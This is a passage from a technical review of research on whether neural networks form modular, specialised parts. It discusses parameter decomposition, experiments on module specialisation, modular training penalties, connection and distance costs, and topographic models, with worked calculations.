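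When the number of lobes was set to two, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures of co-activity tested.

Li and colleagues also found that features in the same lobe have similar directions, much as the parts of a brain region are next to each other. The agreement between the lobes and groups based only on direction was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. A classifier also predicted a feature's lobe better from its direction than from a random direction, by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance but don't measure how sharp the boundaries between lobes are. Features that varied gradually in how typical they are of code would also produce such figures.

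Like Yu and colleagues' modules, the lobes reflect kinds of text. This is expected, because features count as related if they appear within the same 256 tokens. The lobes also aren't separate parts of the wiring, since features with different directions can use all the same units. The researchers didn't ablate any lobes, and they say they haven't explained why this structure forms.

Some groups of features may together represent a single variable rather than form a large part with many functions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each active in one small area of an animal's surroundings and together encode its location. Similarly, many features could each cover a different range of one continuous quantity.

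### Dividing the weights instead

Another approach is to divide the weights themselves, in a way that doesn't depend on neurons. For example, the left table contains the rotated network's weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and the other two tables add up to it.

| | x₁ | x₂ | | x₁ | x₂ | | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.71 | −0.71 | = | 0.71 | 0 | + | 0 | −0.71 |
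| h₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 | | 0.71 | 0 | | 0 | 0.71 |

The middle table handles only x₁ and the right one only x₂. Whenever x₂ is zero, we can remove the right table without changing the output. The two functions are separate again, although each uses both hidden units.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called parameter decomposition. It looks for components that add up to the network's weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. A component can span several layers and include only part of a weight, whereas the masks of Csordás and colleagues keep or remove each weight entirely. In small networks whose functions the researchers knew, the method recovered features in superposition and functions spread over more than one layer.

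The original method took too much computation for large networks because every component was as big as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller pieces, each belonging to one weight matrix. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, like the terms of a singular value decomposition. The plan was to join pieces into larger components afterwards if the network tended to use them together.

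*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. During training, this version searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose partial removal does the most damage to the model's output, and adjusts the pieces to prevent that damage. This is a stricter test than a weight mask, because the output has to stay nearly the same whichever of the unneeded pieces are present.

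The pieces in the attention layers usually extended over several attention heads, so even the heads, which are built into the architecture, didn't match the functions. Most of the functions were small parts of circuits, far smaller than a language domain. For example, two pieces together detect the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also developed a way to cluster the pieces into larger components, but rarely used it because the pieces were usually interpretable on their own.

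Parameter decomposition has shown that a small language model uses different weights for different inputs, but not that these weights form large parts. The method also assumes a weak form of its conclusion, because Bushnaq and colleagues take for granted that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. They note that a network that did couldn't be called modular. In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, one participant adds that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token, as it might for basic language processing.

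*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes a model's activity and weights together, partly to make the method work in deeper and larger models. With this decomposition, researchers could group the pieces of a capable model by the inputs that need them, without naming any domains. They could then remove each group and compare the damage with that from removing random groups of equally important pieces, which would show whether the small mechanisms belong to larger units.

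## Does modular wiring guarantee specialised parts?

Modular wiring did not guarantee specialised parts in experiments by Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, they joined two small recurrent networks with an adjustable number of connections. The two networks specialised strongly only when nearly all the possible connections between them were missing.

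### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

The main experiment uses a network with two modules, each made of 25 densely connected neurons. Each module sees an image of one handwritten digit and has its own outputs. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network has to report the first digit, and otherwise the second. For 0 and 3, the correct answer is 3. Béna and Goodman also trained the network to report the digit that wasn't the answer, to keep the task balanced.

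This task should make specialisation easy. Each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other module, namely whether the other digit is even or odd.

There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. Béna and Goodman varied p, the share of these connections that exist, and calculated the modularity score Q from the number of connections. With n neurons per module, 2n² connections lie inside the modules and 2pn² between them, while chance would put half of them inside:

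Q = 2n²/(2n² + 2pn²) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

| p | Connections in each direction | Share of connections inside modules | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 50% | 0 |
| 11% | about 69 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 1% | about 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

The study measures how closely each module is linked to each digit in three ways:

- Probing: freeze the trained network, then train a new one to identify a digit from the activity of one module alone.
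- Ablation: freeze the trained network and train a new readout to identify the digits from both modules together. Then switch off one module and measure how much worse the readout does on each digit.
- Correlation: compare a module's activity on pairs of examples that share one digit but differ in the other. The more similar the activity, the more closely the module follows the shared digit.

The researchers rescale each result so that 0 means no link and 1 means the strongest possible link. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is half the difference between the two modules' specialisations.

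Suppose a probe identifies the first digit from the first module with 91% accuracy and the second digit with 55% accuracy. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled scores are (0.91 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.9 and (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5. The module's specialisation is the difference, 0.4. If the two scores are swapped for the second module, its specialisation is −0.4 and the network scores 0.4. A network scores 0 if the probe identifies both digits equally well from each module.

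### How few connections it takes

Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, and rose steeply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. At a Q of 0.4, only about 11% of the possible connections between modules are present, so strong specialisation requires even sparser wiring between them. The three measures followed a similar trend, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular definition of specialisation.

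The eight-neuron toy network, with a tenth of its weight between its two groups, also has a Q of 0.4. Its groups are obvious in the table of weights, yet equally separate modules in this experiment hardly specialised. The clusters that Filan and colleagues found in ordinary image networks are far less separate, with up to three-quarters of the weight crossing between them. That separation is probably much too weak to make the clusters specialise, so any specialisation in them needs another explanation.

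The modules fail to specialise because information leaks between them. A module needs only one bit from its neighbour, but 69 connections can carry graded signals over several time steps, and identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. Training does not discourage a module from receiving the whole digit, and that information may even help.

All three measures test what information a module's activity contains, which isn't quite the same as what the module does. A probe can decode a digit from a module's activity even if the module never uses it. Even the ablation measure relies on a newly trained readout instead of the network's own answers. A module could therefore score as unspecialised even if the network depends on it for only one digit. Switching off each module and measuring the damage to the original task would be a stricter test of function.

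Béna and Goodman draw a conclusion for neuroscience as well: finding structural modules in a brain doesn't show that they have different functions.

### Separable inputs and scarce resources

The same study found that modules are more likely to specialise when the features of the environment are separable. In photographs they often are not. A horse often has a green background and a car a grey one, so recognising the background helps identify the object. Béna and Goodman imitated this by making the two digits equal more often. The modules then specialised less, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters and each module saw a different set of letters.

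Scarce resources also encourage specialisation, but which resource matters depends on the inputs. When each module receives only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules matters most, since information about the other digit can reach a module only through them. When both modules receive both digits, specialisation is much weaker and depends mainly on the number of neurons. The modules begin to specialise in different digits when each is too small to recognise both.

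This can be reconciled with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks too small for their tasks share more weights between tasks, if spare capacity allows a network to do the same job twice. Their arithmetic networks were more likely to use one adder for two sums when they were short of neurons. When two modules both see both digits, neither can learn to recognise both if it has too few neurons.

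Modules also specialised more when they fed into a common output layer, or when their activity had to pass through a narrow layer of five neurons before reaching the output. With separate outputs, the module with the largest output value determines the answer. Often one module determines every answer, so it needs information about both digits and appears unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that determining the answer and supplying information are arguably different functions, a difference their measures don't detect.

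Specialisation also changed during a single trial. In networks with many connections between the modules, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy images, specialisation kept falling because each time step brought new information to exchange. When only one digit was visible, both modules specialised in that digit until the other appeared. A single score for a module can therefore hide a change in its function.

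A different recurrent network gave a similar result on a working-memory task that involved remembering two independent streams of information. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports that the network's two predefined groups of neurons took on different functions only with a penalty on mutual information, which is how much the activity of one group reveals about the other's. Without the penalty, the neurons responded to mixtures of the two streams, even though the streams were separate in the task. When the penalty was applied, the groups' functions separated before their connections did, so separate wiring can be a result of specialisation as well as a cause.

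### A mathematical case for clean divisions

In Béna and Goodman's toy network, separate inputs strongly encouraged specialisation. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how cleanly the inputs and outputs must be divided for a module to learn a general rule rather than a mixture of the rule and memorised cases.

In one example, eight objects are each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three properties as numbers, each +1 or −1, along with a separate signal for each object that identifies it. Some of the network's outputs depend only on the properties, while others are different for every object.

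The network can work out a colour-dependent output by using the colour input or by memorising which names belong to red objects. Both methods work for familiar objects, but only the first works for a new one. Jarvis and colleagues call the solution systematic if the outputs that depend on properties use only the properties, and the properties don't affect the object-specific outputs.

Because there are three properties, a module that sees only the properties can learn from three examples, provided that no example can be calculated from the other two. Among the eight objects, this condition fails only when two of the three examples are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects, 32 avoid opposites, so three random examples are enough 57% of the time. Four random examples are enough 91% of the time (64 of 70 choices). Learning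 all the names would take all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which have at least one hidden layer but no nonlinear function:

output = W₂ × W₁ × input

W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after the hidden layer. Such a network can compute only weighted sums, but the way it learns is complicated, though it can still be solved exactly. Starting from small random weights, the network learns a few patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs. Each pattern is one term of a singular value decomposition, and training strengthens the pattern as a whole.

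The colour output is correlated with the colour input, but also with the names of the four red objects and, negatively, with the names of the four blue ones. These correlations belong to one pattern, so the network learns them together and mixes rules with names.

The colour input matches the colour output on all eight objects, so its weight is proportional to 8. Each name is active for only one object, so its weight is proportional to 1. For each object, the colour input therefore supplies 8/9 of the answer and the name supplies 1/9. If the network receives k copies of each name, the names' share is k/(8 + k).

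Dividing the hidden layer helps only if the division is complete:

| Hidden layer | Do names affect the outputs for properties? | Do properties affect the object-specific outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | yes | yes |
| Divided by outputs only | yes | no |
| Divided by inputs and outputs | no | no |

If the designer divides only the outputs, each module has its own outputs but still receives every input. The colour module then still uses the names. It learns just the rule only if its inputs and outputs contain nothing but the shared properties. If the designer assigns even one object-specific output to this module, the network again behaves as if undivided.

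"Specialise" has a stricter meaning here than in the ablation studies. When each module has its own outputs, switching one off affects only those outputs, so both are functional modules in the ordinary sense. Jarvis and colleagues would still say the colour module hasn't specialised, because it reaches its answers partly through names.

Their proof also addresses only whether the names have any influence, however small. In the example the influence is one-ninth, but with ten properties and 1,024 objects, the same calculation gives 1/1,025 if the network trains on all the objects and has one copy of each name. A network can therefore fail the definition and still follow the rule almost perfectly. The proof shows that perfect separation requires a clean division, but a less clean division may be good enough in practice.

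An experiment with nonlinear image networks supports this more moderate reading. Each input showed three handwritten digits in a row, forming a number from 0 to 999. One set of 30 outputs identified the three digits separately, and another set of 1,000 identified the complete number. The researchers compared an undivided convolutional network with one that had two parallel sets of layers, each with half the filters and its own set of outputs.

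In the undivided network, the error on single digits could not fall to its final level until the error on complete numbers was low. In the divided network, the layers for single digits learned without this delay, and only they did well on new images. Both sets of layers still received the whole image, so the network was divided only by its outputs. This was less than the complete division in the theory, but it still brought a large benefit.

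To meet the exact condition, a designer has to know before training which inputs and outputs belong together. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that finding this division automatically is an unsolved problem.

### Training the wiring apart

One could also let the network choose what each part does and only require the parts to be separate. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, did this by adding a term to the training objective. They first assign the neurons of two neighbouring layers to k groups and measure how separate the groups are:

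C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

In the toy network, this gives 6.48/6.56 = 0.99. The groups contain only 90% of the absolute weight, but squaring makes the large weights count for more. If all weights are equal and the groups are the same size, C is 1/k.

Golechha and colleagues used a version of spectral clustering and found that the groups in ordinary networks are "highly enmeshed". With two groups, C was about 0.6 in a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 by chance. The table shows their results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after they trained it to separate the groups.

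| Number of groups | Chance level, 1/k | Before training for separation | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The values before training are weak evidence. The chance level of 1/k holds only for groups of equal size. If one group contains 72% of the neurons in both layers and the other 28%, random weights already give C ≈ 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.6. The published algorithm also groups each layer's neurons separately and doesn't specify how to pair the groups across layers. Pairing them wrongly would lower C to 0.01 in the toy network, although its groups are almost perfectly separate. Filan and colleagues' comparison with shuffled weights is better evidence, and it also shows that the groups in ordinary networks are weak.

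The training method subtracts λ × C from the usual error, where λ sets how much separation counts. The groups don't have to exist beforehand. Golechha and colleagues divide the neurons into equal blocks in numerical order, because starting from the clusters they had found brought no lasting advantage. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, without errors and with complete separation in every component.

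### Smaller circuits but no clearer functions

To test whether separation simplifies the network, the researchers removed weights step by step until only those needed for a given CIFAR-10 class remained, and repeated this for each class. Networks trained without the extra term needed 61% more weights per class on average than those trained with it.

Removing the connections between groups can't directly account for this. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 such connections, or 0.4% of the network's 271,424 weights. That count may be too low, since four equal groups in a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs have 3,072 connections between them. But even 3,072 is only about 1% of the total, so the remaining weights must have changed too.

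A smaller circuit for each class doesn't mean that each group has its own function. The researchers tested for this by switching groups off, or leaving only one on, and measuring which abilities remained. They trained a version of Gemma, a small open language model, on chemistry questions from several subject areas. None of its groups specialised in an area, and the model performed worse than one without the separation.

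In GPT-2, the researchers turned off all but one of the four groups in a single layer. For 80% of the examples, no group was sufficient by itself in the separated model. An ordinary model with arbitrary groups did much better on this test. If separation had made each group responsible for one kind of text, a single group should have been enough more often. In the other tests of this kind, the two types of model behaved alike.

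*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) claimed that training for separation produces different, disjoint and smaller circuits. The first version of the 2025 paper repeated this claim and reported that groups in the CIFAR-10 network specialised in different classes. The later version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, keeps the result about smaller circuits but concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

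One possible reason is that the groups are separate only within the weight tables that the training targets, which in GPT-2 were those leading into the feed-forward neurons. Attention and the running sum can still mix information from all the groups before the next feed-forward layer. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their measure may operate at the wrong scale. Separating whole pathways through several layers would be a better test, since information would have fewer ways around the boundaries.

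### Specialised experts, by training or by design

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model have no direct connections to each other within a layer, yet in language models they usually specialise in a mix of topics or in narrow operations. In these models, separate wiring allows the experts to divide the work but does not determine how they divide it.

In gradient routing, which Golechha and colleagues describe, the designer decides beforehand which expert learns which task. The designer can then remove an ability by removing its expert. This shows that training can put a function in a chosen place, but it isn't evidence that the function would have formed a separate part otherwise. In MONET, another design they describe, experts learn during training to handle different types of input instead of being assigned tasks, although the design still aims for each expert to have a single meaning.

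A function may also depend on a combination of experts. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) uses modules that differ and can combine in different ways. It examines when they form pathways, as brain regions do when they work together on a complex function. Ablating one expert at a time could miss such a pathway, because an expert may belong to several pathways.

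## Do costs on connections, distance or activity make modules form?

Golechha and colleagues directly rewarded their networks for keeping groups of neurons apart. Brains may have become modular without any such reward. Connections use material and energy, so modules could be a side effect of saving on wiring. Researchers have tested this idea by penalizing connections, activity or distance in artificial networks. These penalties produce separate parts in small networks, but the clearest cases come from tasks whose inputs or outputs were already separate.

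### Evolving networks that pay for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks instead of training them. Each network had at most 14 hidden neurons in three layers. Its eight inputs acted as a retina, with four pixels on the left and four on the right, and it had to report whether both sides showed a target pattern. It could do this by judging each side separately and then combining the two results.

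1. Start with 1,000 random networks and test each one on all 256 possible images.
2. Copy the better networks, with random mutations that add, remove or change connections.
3. Repeat for 25,000 generations.

Clune and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment, 50 times each. The first compared networks only on performance. The second also favored networks with a lower total squared connection length, but only in about a quarter of the comparisons.

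They measured modularity with a version of Q, which is the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. A network's Q is the highest score an algorithm can find when dividing it into modules.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with neurons that exactly solve the left and right halves | 0% | 39% |
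| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

A high Q by itself would be weak evidence of modules. In a ring of 12 neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, no part differs from any other, but cutting the ring into three equal arcs keeps 9 of the 12 connections inside the arcs. A third would be expected there by chance, so Q = 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42. A network with few connections can therefore have a high Q without having distinct parts. Clune and colleagues found that networks with lower connection costs tended to have a higher Q even among random networks, whatever their performance. Adding a connection cost also raised Q on a problem that doesn't divide into separate parts, which was to report whether any four pixels were on.

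The second and third rows of the table are better evidence because they show that the modules often matched the two halves of the problem. The closeness of the left pixels to each other doesn't fully explain this, since modularity was also higher when the cost depended only on the number of connections, and when the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs.

To find out why selection for performance alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity (Q). Networks with perfect performance existed at many levels of modularity, but those with the lowest connection cost were modular. Selection for performance alone doesn't favor any of these perfect networks over the others, so adding a connection cost tips selection toward the modular ones.

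Modular networks also adapted faster. The researchers took networks with perfect scores and changed the question from whether both sides showed a target to whether either side did. The networks penalized for connections needed a median of 3 generations to reach a perfect score again, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse change, the medians were 12 and 222.5.

### Five calculations in one network

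*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) tested a related cost in larger networks with ordinary training. The main network receives two numbers, a and b, as seven binary digits each. It has to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, keeping only the last seven binary digits of each result. Each result has its own block of seven outputs. The network has three fully connected hidden layers of 300 neurons and no branches.

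The training objective is the average error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Shi and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from 0 to 10, on a scale where 5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1 in the objective. They measured what each of the 194,700 weights contributed to each rule.

1. Set one weight to zero and measure the average squared change in each rule's outputs. This gives the weight five scores, which are then divided by the typical squared size of each rule's output.
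2. For each rule, select the quarter of the weights in each table with the highest scores, excluding weights with practically no effect.
3. For each selected weight, calculate the shares p₁ to p₅ of its importance that belong to the five rules, counting only the rules for which it was selected. Its concentration is

   z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 0.2)/0.8

4. Average z over the selected weights, giving more influence to the more important ones. The result is the score M.

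A weight that matters for only one rule has a z of 1. If it matters equally for two rules, z is 0.375, and if it matters equally for all five, z is 0.

Without a penalty, the median M was 0.278 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.375 for those into the second and 0.277 for those into the third. For the third layer, the median rose to 0.481 at penalty strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. A weight would score 0.883 if about 95% of its importance were in one rule and 5% in another. Raising the strength to 10 brought no further gain, with a median of 0.874. The weights into the first layer remained much less specialised at every strength.

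This separation also took time to develop. At strength 5, the third layer's median rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000.

The increase in M is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, which the study doesn't report. If each rule selected a random quarter of the weights, and all selected weights were equally important, M would be about 0.51. The rules in the unpenalised network therefore share more of their important weights than they would by chance. But a strong penalty leaves far fewer weights to select, and small random sets rarely overlap. If each rule selected a random 5%, M would be about 0.88.

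Those random sets come from all the weights, but the real sets can contain only weights that survived the penalty, so the real sets would overlap more. A fair baseline would shuffle each rule's scores among the surviving weights. The penalty probably increases specialisation, but the difference between 0.277 and 0.883 may exaggerate how much.

### What the separate outputs explain

The separate output blocks probably account for much of the specialisation in the deepest layer. A weight into an output neuron can affect only one rule, and a penalty removes many of these weights. If this leaves a neuron in the third hidden layer with output weights for only one rule, every weight into that neuron also affects only that rule and so has a z of 1. Specialisation can spread backwards from the outputs in this way, which fits the finding that it was strongest in the deepest layer.

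Shi and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference between layers. They prove that in a linear model, an L1 penalty can find exactly the inputs each task needs if, among other conditions, those inputs aren't too strongly correlated with the others. They suggest that early layers hold features that several rules share, and that later layers make the features easier to separate. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover the training of a nonlinear network.

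The separate outputs also affect the main functional test. Shi and colleagues kept only the weights selected for one rule and set the rest to zero. The network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. But the weights selected for addition can't include any output weights of the other four rules, since those weights have no effect on addition. Keeping only the addition weights disconnects the other rules' outputs from the hidden layers, so their predictions become constants. The other rules would fail this test even if all five shared the same hidden neurons.

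With a penalty of strength 5, a small set of weights could apply each rule almost as accurately as the full network. Without a penalty, the sets were larger and applied the rules less accurately. The penalty therefore concentrated each calculation in fewer weights, but the test doesn't show that these calculations were separate in the hidden layers.

A stricter test would keep the output weights intact and remove only the hidden weights selected for one rule. Another test would train the same network with a single output block and an extra input that identifies the rule, to see whether the penalty still separates the rules. Csordás and colleagues used that arrangement without the penalty for addition and multiplication, and the two operations shared weights essential to both. Shi and colleagues list the predefined rules and outputs among their study's limitations.

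They obtained similar results with logical rules, with pairs of handwritten digits, and in a small two-block transformer. In the transformer, the weights selected for a rule again preserved that rule better than the others, but the difference varied between rules. All these networks had separate outputs for each rule, so the problem remains.

Finally, Shi and colleagues recombined the extracted parts without further training. To compute a(a + b), they passed a and b to the addition part, then passed its output and a to the multiplication part. They also computed a² and ab separately and added the results. At strengths 5 and 10, both methods matched or exceeded the accuracy of the full network computing a(a + b) directly.

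This shows that the extracted parts can do useful calculations, but recombining them doesn't require a modular network. Each part was a separate masked copy of the network, and the researchers passed the answers from one copy to the next. They could have done the same with two intact copies by reading only the addition outputs of the first and the multiplication outputs of the second. Recombination also worked in networks trained without a penalty.

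### Why the form of the penalty matters

Shi and colleagues compared the L1 penalty used in these experiments with an L2 penalty. At strength 5, the L2 penalty left many more weights in the set for each rule, lowered accuracy on that rule and produced less specialisation in the deeper layers. A penalty on the square roots of the weights worked about as well as L1.

The earlier example of a rotated network shows one reason for this. The table compares its hidden weights before rotation (1, 0, 0 and 1) and after (all 0.71 in absolute value).

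| Hidden weights | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paths | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed paths | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The L1 penalty is larger for the mixed version, whereas the L2 penalty is the same for both. L2 also pushes small weights only weakly toward zero, so many weak connections remain.

An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee modules. In the networks Filan and colleagues trained on digits with this penalty, the weights were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of the same weights. Those networks had only one task, and a network can reduce its connections without forming large groups.

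### Noise that grows with activity

Training can also penalize activity. Real neurons fire with some randomness, and the variation tends to grow with the firing rate. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* models this with noise whose variance is proportional to |h|^α, where h is a neuron's activity. The variance is constant when α = 0 and grows in proportion to activity when α = 1, as in a Poisson process.

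The task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons. Without noise or with constant noise, it mixed the inputs. With α = 1 or α = 2, four separate pathways formed.

A mixed network can give correct answers if the effects of the irrelevant inputs cancel out. For example, the second input might raise the first output through one neuron and lower it by the same amount through another. Noise disturbs the two neurons independently, so the effects no longer cancel exactly. Networks with separate pathways don't depend on this cancellation.

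The researchers also derived a penalty that has a similar effect without any noise. For every connection, it multiplies the squared weight by the activity of the sending neuron:

penalty = sum of w² × |h|^α

The penalty is larger when a neuron is both very active and strongly connected to the next layer. In the example with two hidden units, each unit's squared outgoing weights add up to 1 in both the separate and the mixed version, so for α = 1 the penalty is |h₁| + |h₂|.

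| Inputs | Penalty with separate paths | Penalty with mixed paths |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Separation lowers the penalty here only when the two inputs are rarely active together. This agrees with an experiment in which a linear network with Poisson noise formed separate pathways when only one input was active at a time. For α = 2, the penalty is h₁² + h₂², which rotation doesn't change, and linear networks with the corresponding noise did remain mixed. Nonlinear networks separated even when their inputs varied independently and were active together.

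Networks also became less modular with activation functions that level off at a maximum than with ones that don't, much as Wang's group found in recurrent networks. Dropout can also encourage separation, and the derivation suggests this is because switching off a neuron at random causes a larger disturbance when the neuron is more active.

With the penalty, the network still combined inputs when the task required it. When two of the functions each required a mixture of the second and third inputs, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept all four pathways apart afterwards. When the task required mixing the results instead, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

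The number of training examples this method needed to form separate pathways grew exponentially with the number of functions. If one function required 10 examples, four would require roughly 4 × 10⁴ = 40,000 by the study's estimate. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input, a network needs examples that are close together in every dimension. This could limit the method in tasks with many independent parts, which would seem to benefit most from modules.

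### Separate modules for each direction of movement

The experiments above had a known correct answer for every example. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The agents moved through small grids to reach a goal, either avoiding moving obstacles or choosing the correct one of two keys. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output for each direction of movement.

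Soligo and colleagues gave each neuron a position and charged the network for each connection:

cost = log(1 + adjusted distance × |w|)

The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. At an adjusted distance of 1, the penalty is 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two weights of 1, but log 3 ≈ 1.10 for a single weight of 2. Training also regularly swapped neurons within a layer if this shortened the connections. Swapping and the distance penalty together produced more modular networks than either alone.

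With a strong enough cost, each network formed separate modules for movement along different axes. The researchers first looked for modules with an algorithm that maximises Q, but it tended to divide the network into groups covering too few layers. They therefore merged neighbouring groups when merging made the modules more isolated or brought them closer to groups of neurons with correlated activity.

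They tested the modules by setting all the weights in one of them to −50. In an example from the three-dimensional grid, this reduced forward and backward movements by 83%. In an example from the key task, it reduced up and down movements by 95%. When the connection cost was lower, the modules were less independent, and disabling the left-right module reduced left and right movements by only 42%.

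These reductions partly result from the method, because each module includes the outputs for its own directions, and large negative weights into an output directly suppress that action. A more convincing result comes from the obstacle tasks, where the remaining actions were no more likely to end in failure, so the other modules could apparently still make sensible decisions.

At the point where modules emerged, the success rate was 11.4% lower in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% lower in the key task. The modules remained connected where the task required it. In the key task, both modules needed the input indicating which key was correct, and both continued to use it at every level of cost. In the video game Pong, where the agent has little to navigate, only one module formed.

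### Giving neurons a location

Neurons in a cortical region are close together and similar in function. Neurons in an ordinary network layer have no positions, and renumbering them changes neither the error nor an L1 or L2 penalty. A network can therefore form a contiguous region only if its designer gives the neurons positions.

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, did this with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They placed the 400 neurons of a recurrent network on a 20 × 20 grid and trained it on the 20 cognitive tasks that Wang's group had used. A connection between two neurons at distance d costs

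|w| × (1 + A × d)

where A sets how much distance matters. At A = 1, a connection over a distance of 0.6 costs 1.6 times as much as one of the same strength with no length. The training procedure also swapped neurons when this lowered the total cost.

About 100 neurons near the middle of the grid remained important. Liu and colleagues grouped them by task variance, the measure that Wang's group had used, and found that neurons in the same functional group tended to be neighbours. They then counted the neurons with no neighbour from their own group and compared this count with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Networks trained with the distance cost had clearly fewer isolated neurons than the rearrangements, but networks trained with a plain L1 penalty or no penalty did not.

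The other networks failed because their neurons had no meaningful locations. They may still have had functional groups, which Wang's group had found in networks without a distance cost. Liu and colleagues built in the grid, the cost and the swapping, but training determined which functional groups formed and where on the grid they ended up. The researchers didn't ablate the groups, so the study provides more evidence about where the groups are than about how independently they work.

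The distance cost didn't make the networks perform worse. On the grid, networks trained with it made fewer errors than L1 networks with the same number of active neurons. When the neurons were on a line, or when the network had to learn a set of 84 more complex tasks, the two methods performed about equally well.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) started with a much larger network that others had already trained, Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes images, sound and text. To make their model, Topo-Omni, they arranged the network's units on one continuous sheet and trained it further with two objectives. One preserved the model's abilities, and the other rewarded similar responses in neighbouring units.

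The researchers then tested the model with localisers used in brain scanning. Clusters for faces, scenes, objects, words and body parts appeared in the vision portion of the sheet, and clusters for speech and voices in the audio portion. The language portion contained separate areas for language, difficult arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Training used no brain data or category labels. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that suppressing a cluster selectively impaired the model's perception.

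Some of these preferences were weak. The study measures them with d′, which usually means the difference between two average responses divided by their standard deviation. For faces, d′ was 0.36. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen response to a face would exceed one to another kind of image about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. On the same assumption, the d′ of 1.39 for sentences compared with non-words corresponds to about 84%, and the d′ of 0.15 for beliefs compared with outdated photographs corresponds to about 54%.

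Much of the large-scale layout was also built in. Qwen2.5-Omni already had separate components for vision and sound, which are branches in the sense used by Voss and colleagues. The smoothness objective rewards similar neighbours, so some clustering was almost certain. The designers didn't specify which categories would form clusters or where the clusters would lie within each portion.

A comparison model without the smoothness objective matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as Topo-Omni did. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the models to predict activity in 12 visual regions of the human brain, Topo-Omni's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the comparison model or the original Qwen model in 11 regions, and the difference in the other was tiny. Han and colleagues likewise found different neurons for language and reasoning in language models trained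 without a spatial cost. The smoothness objective therefore seems mainly to have gathered units with similar functions together rather than to have created those functions.

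## Which tasks and data favour separate units over mixed ones?

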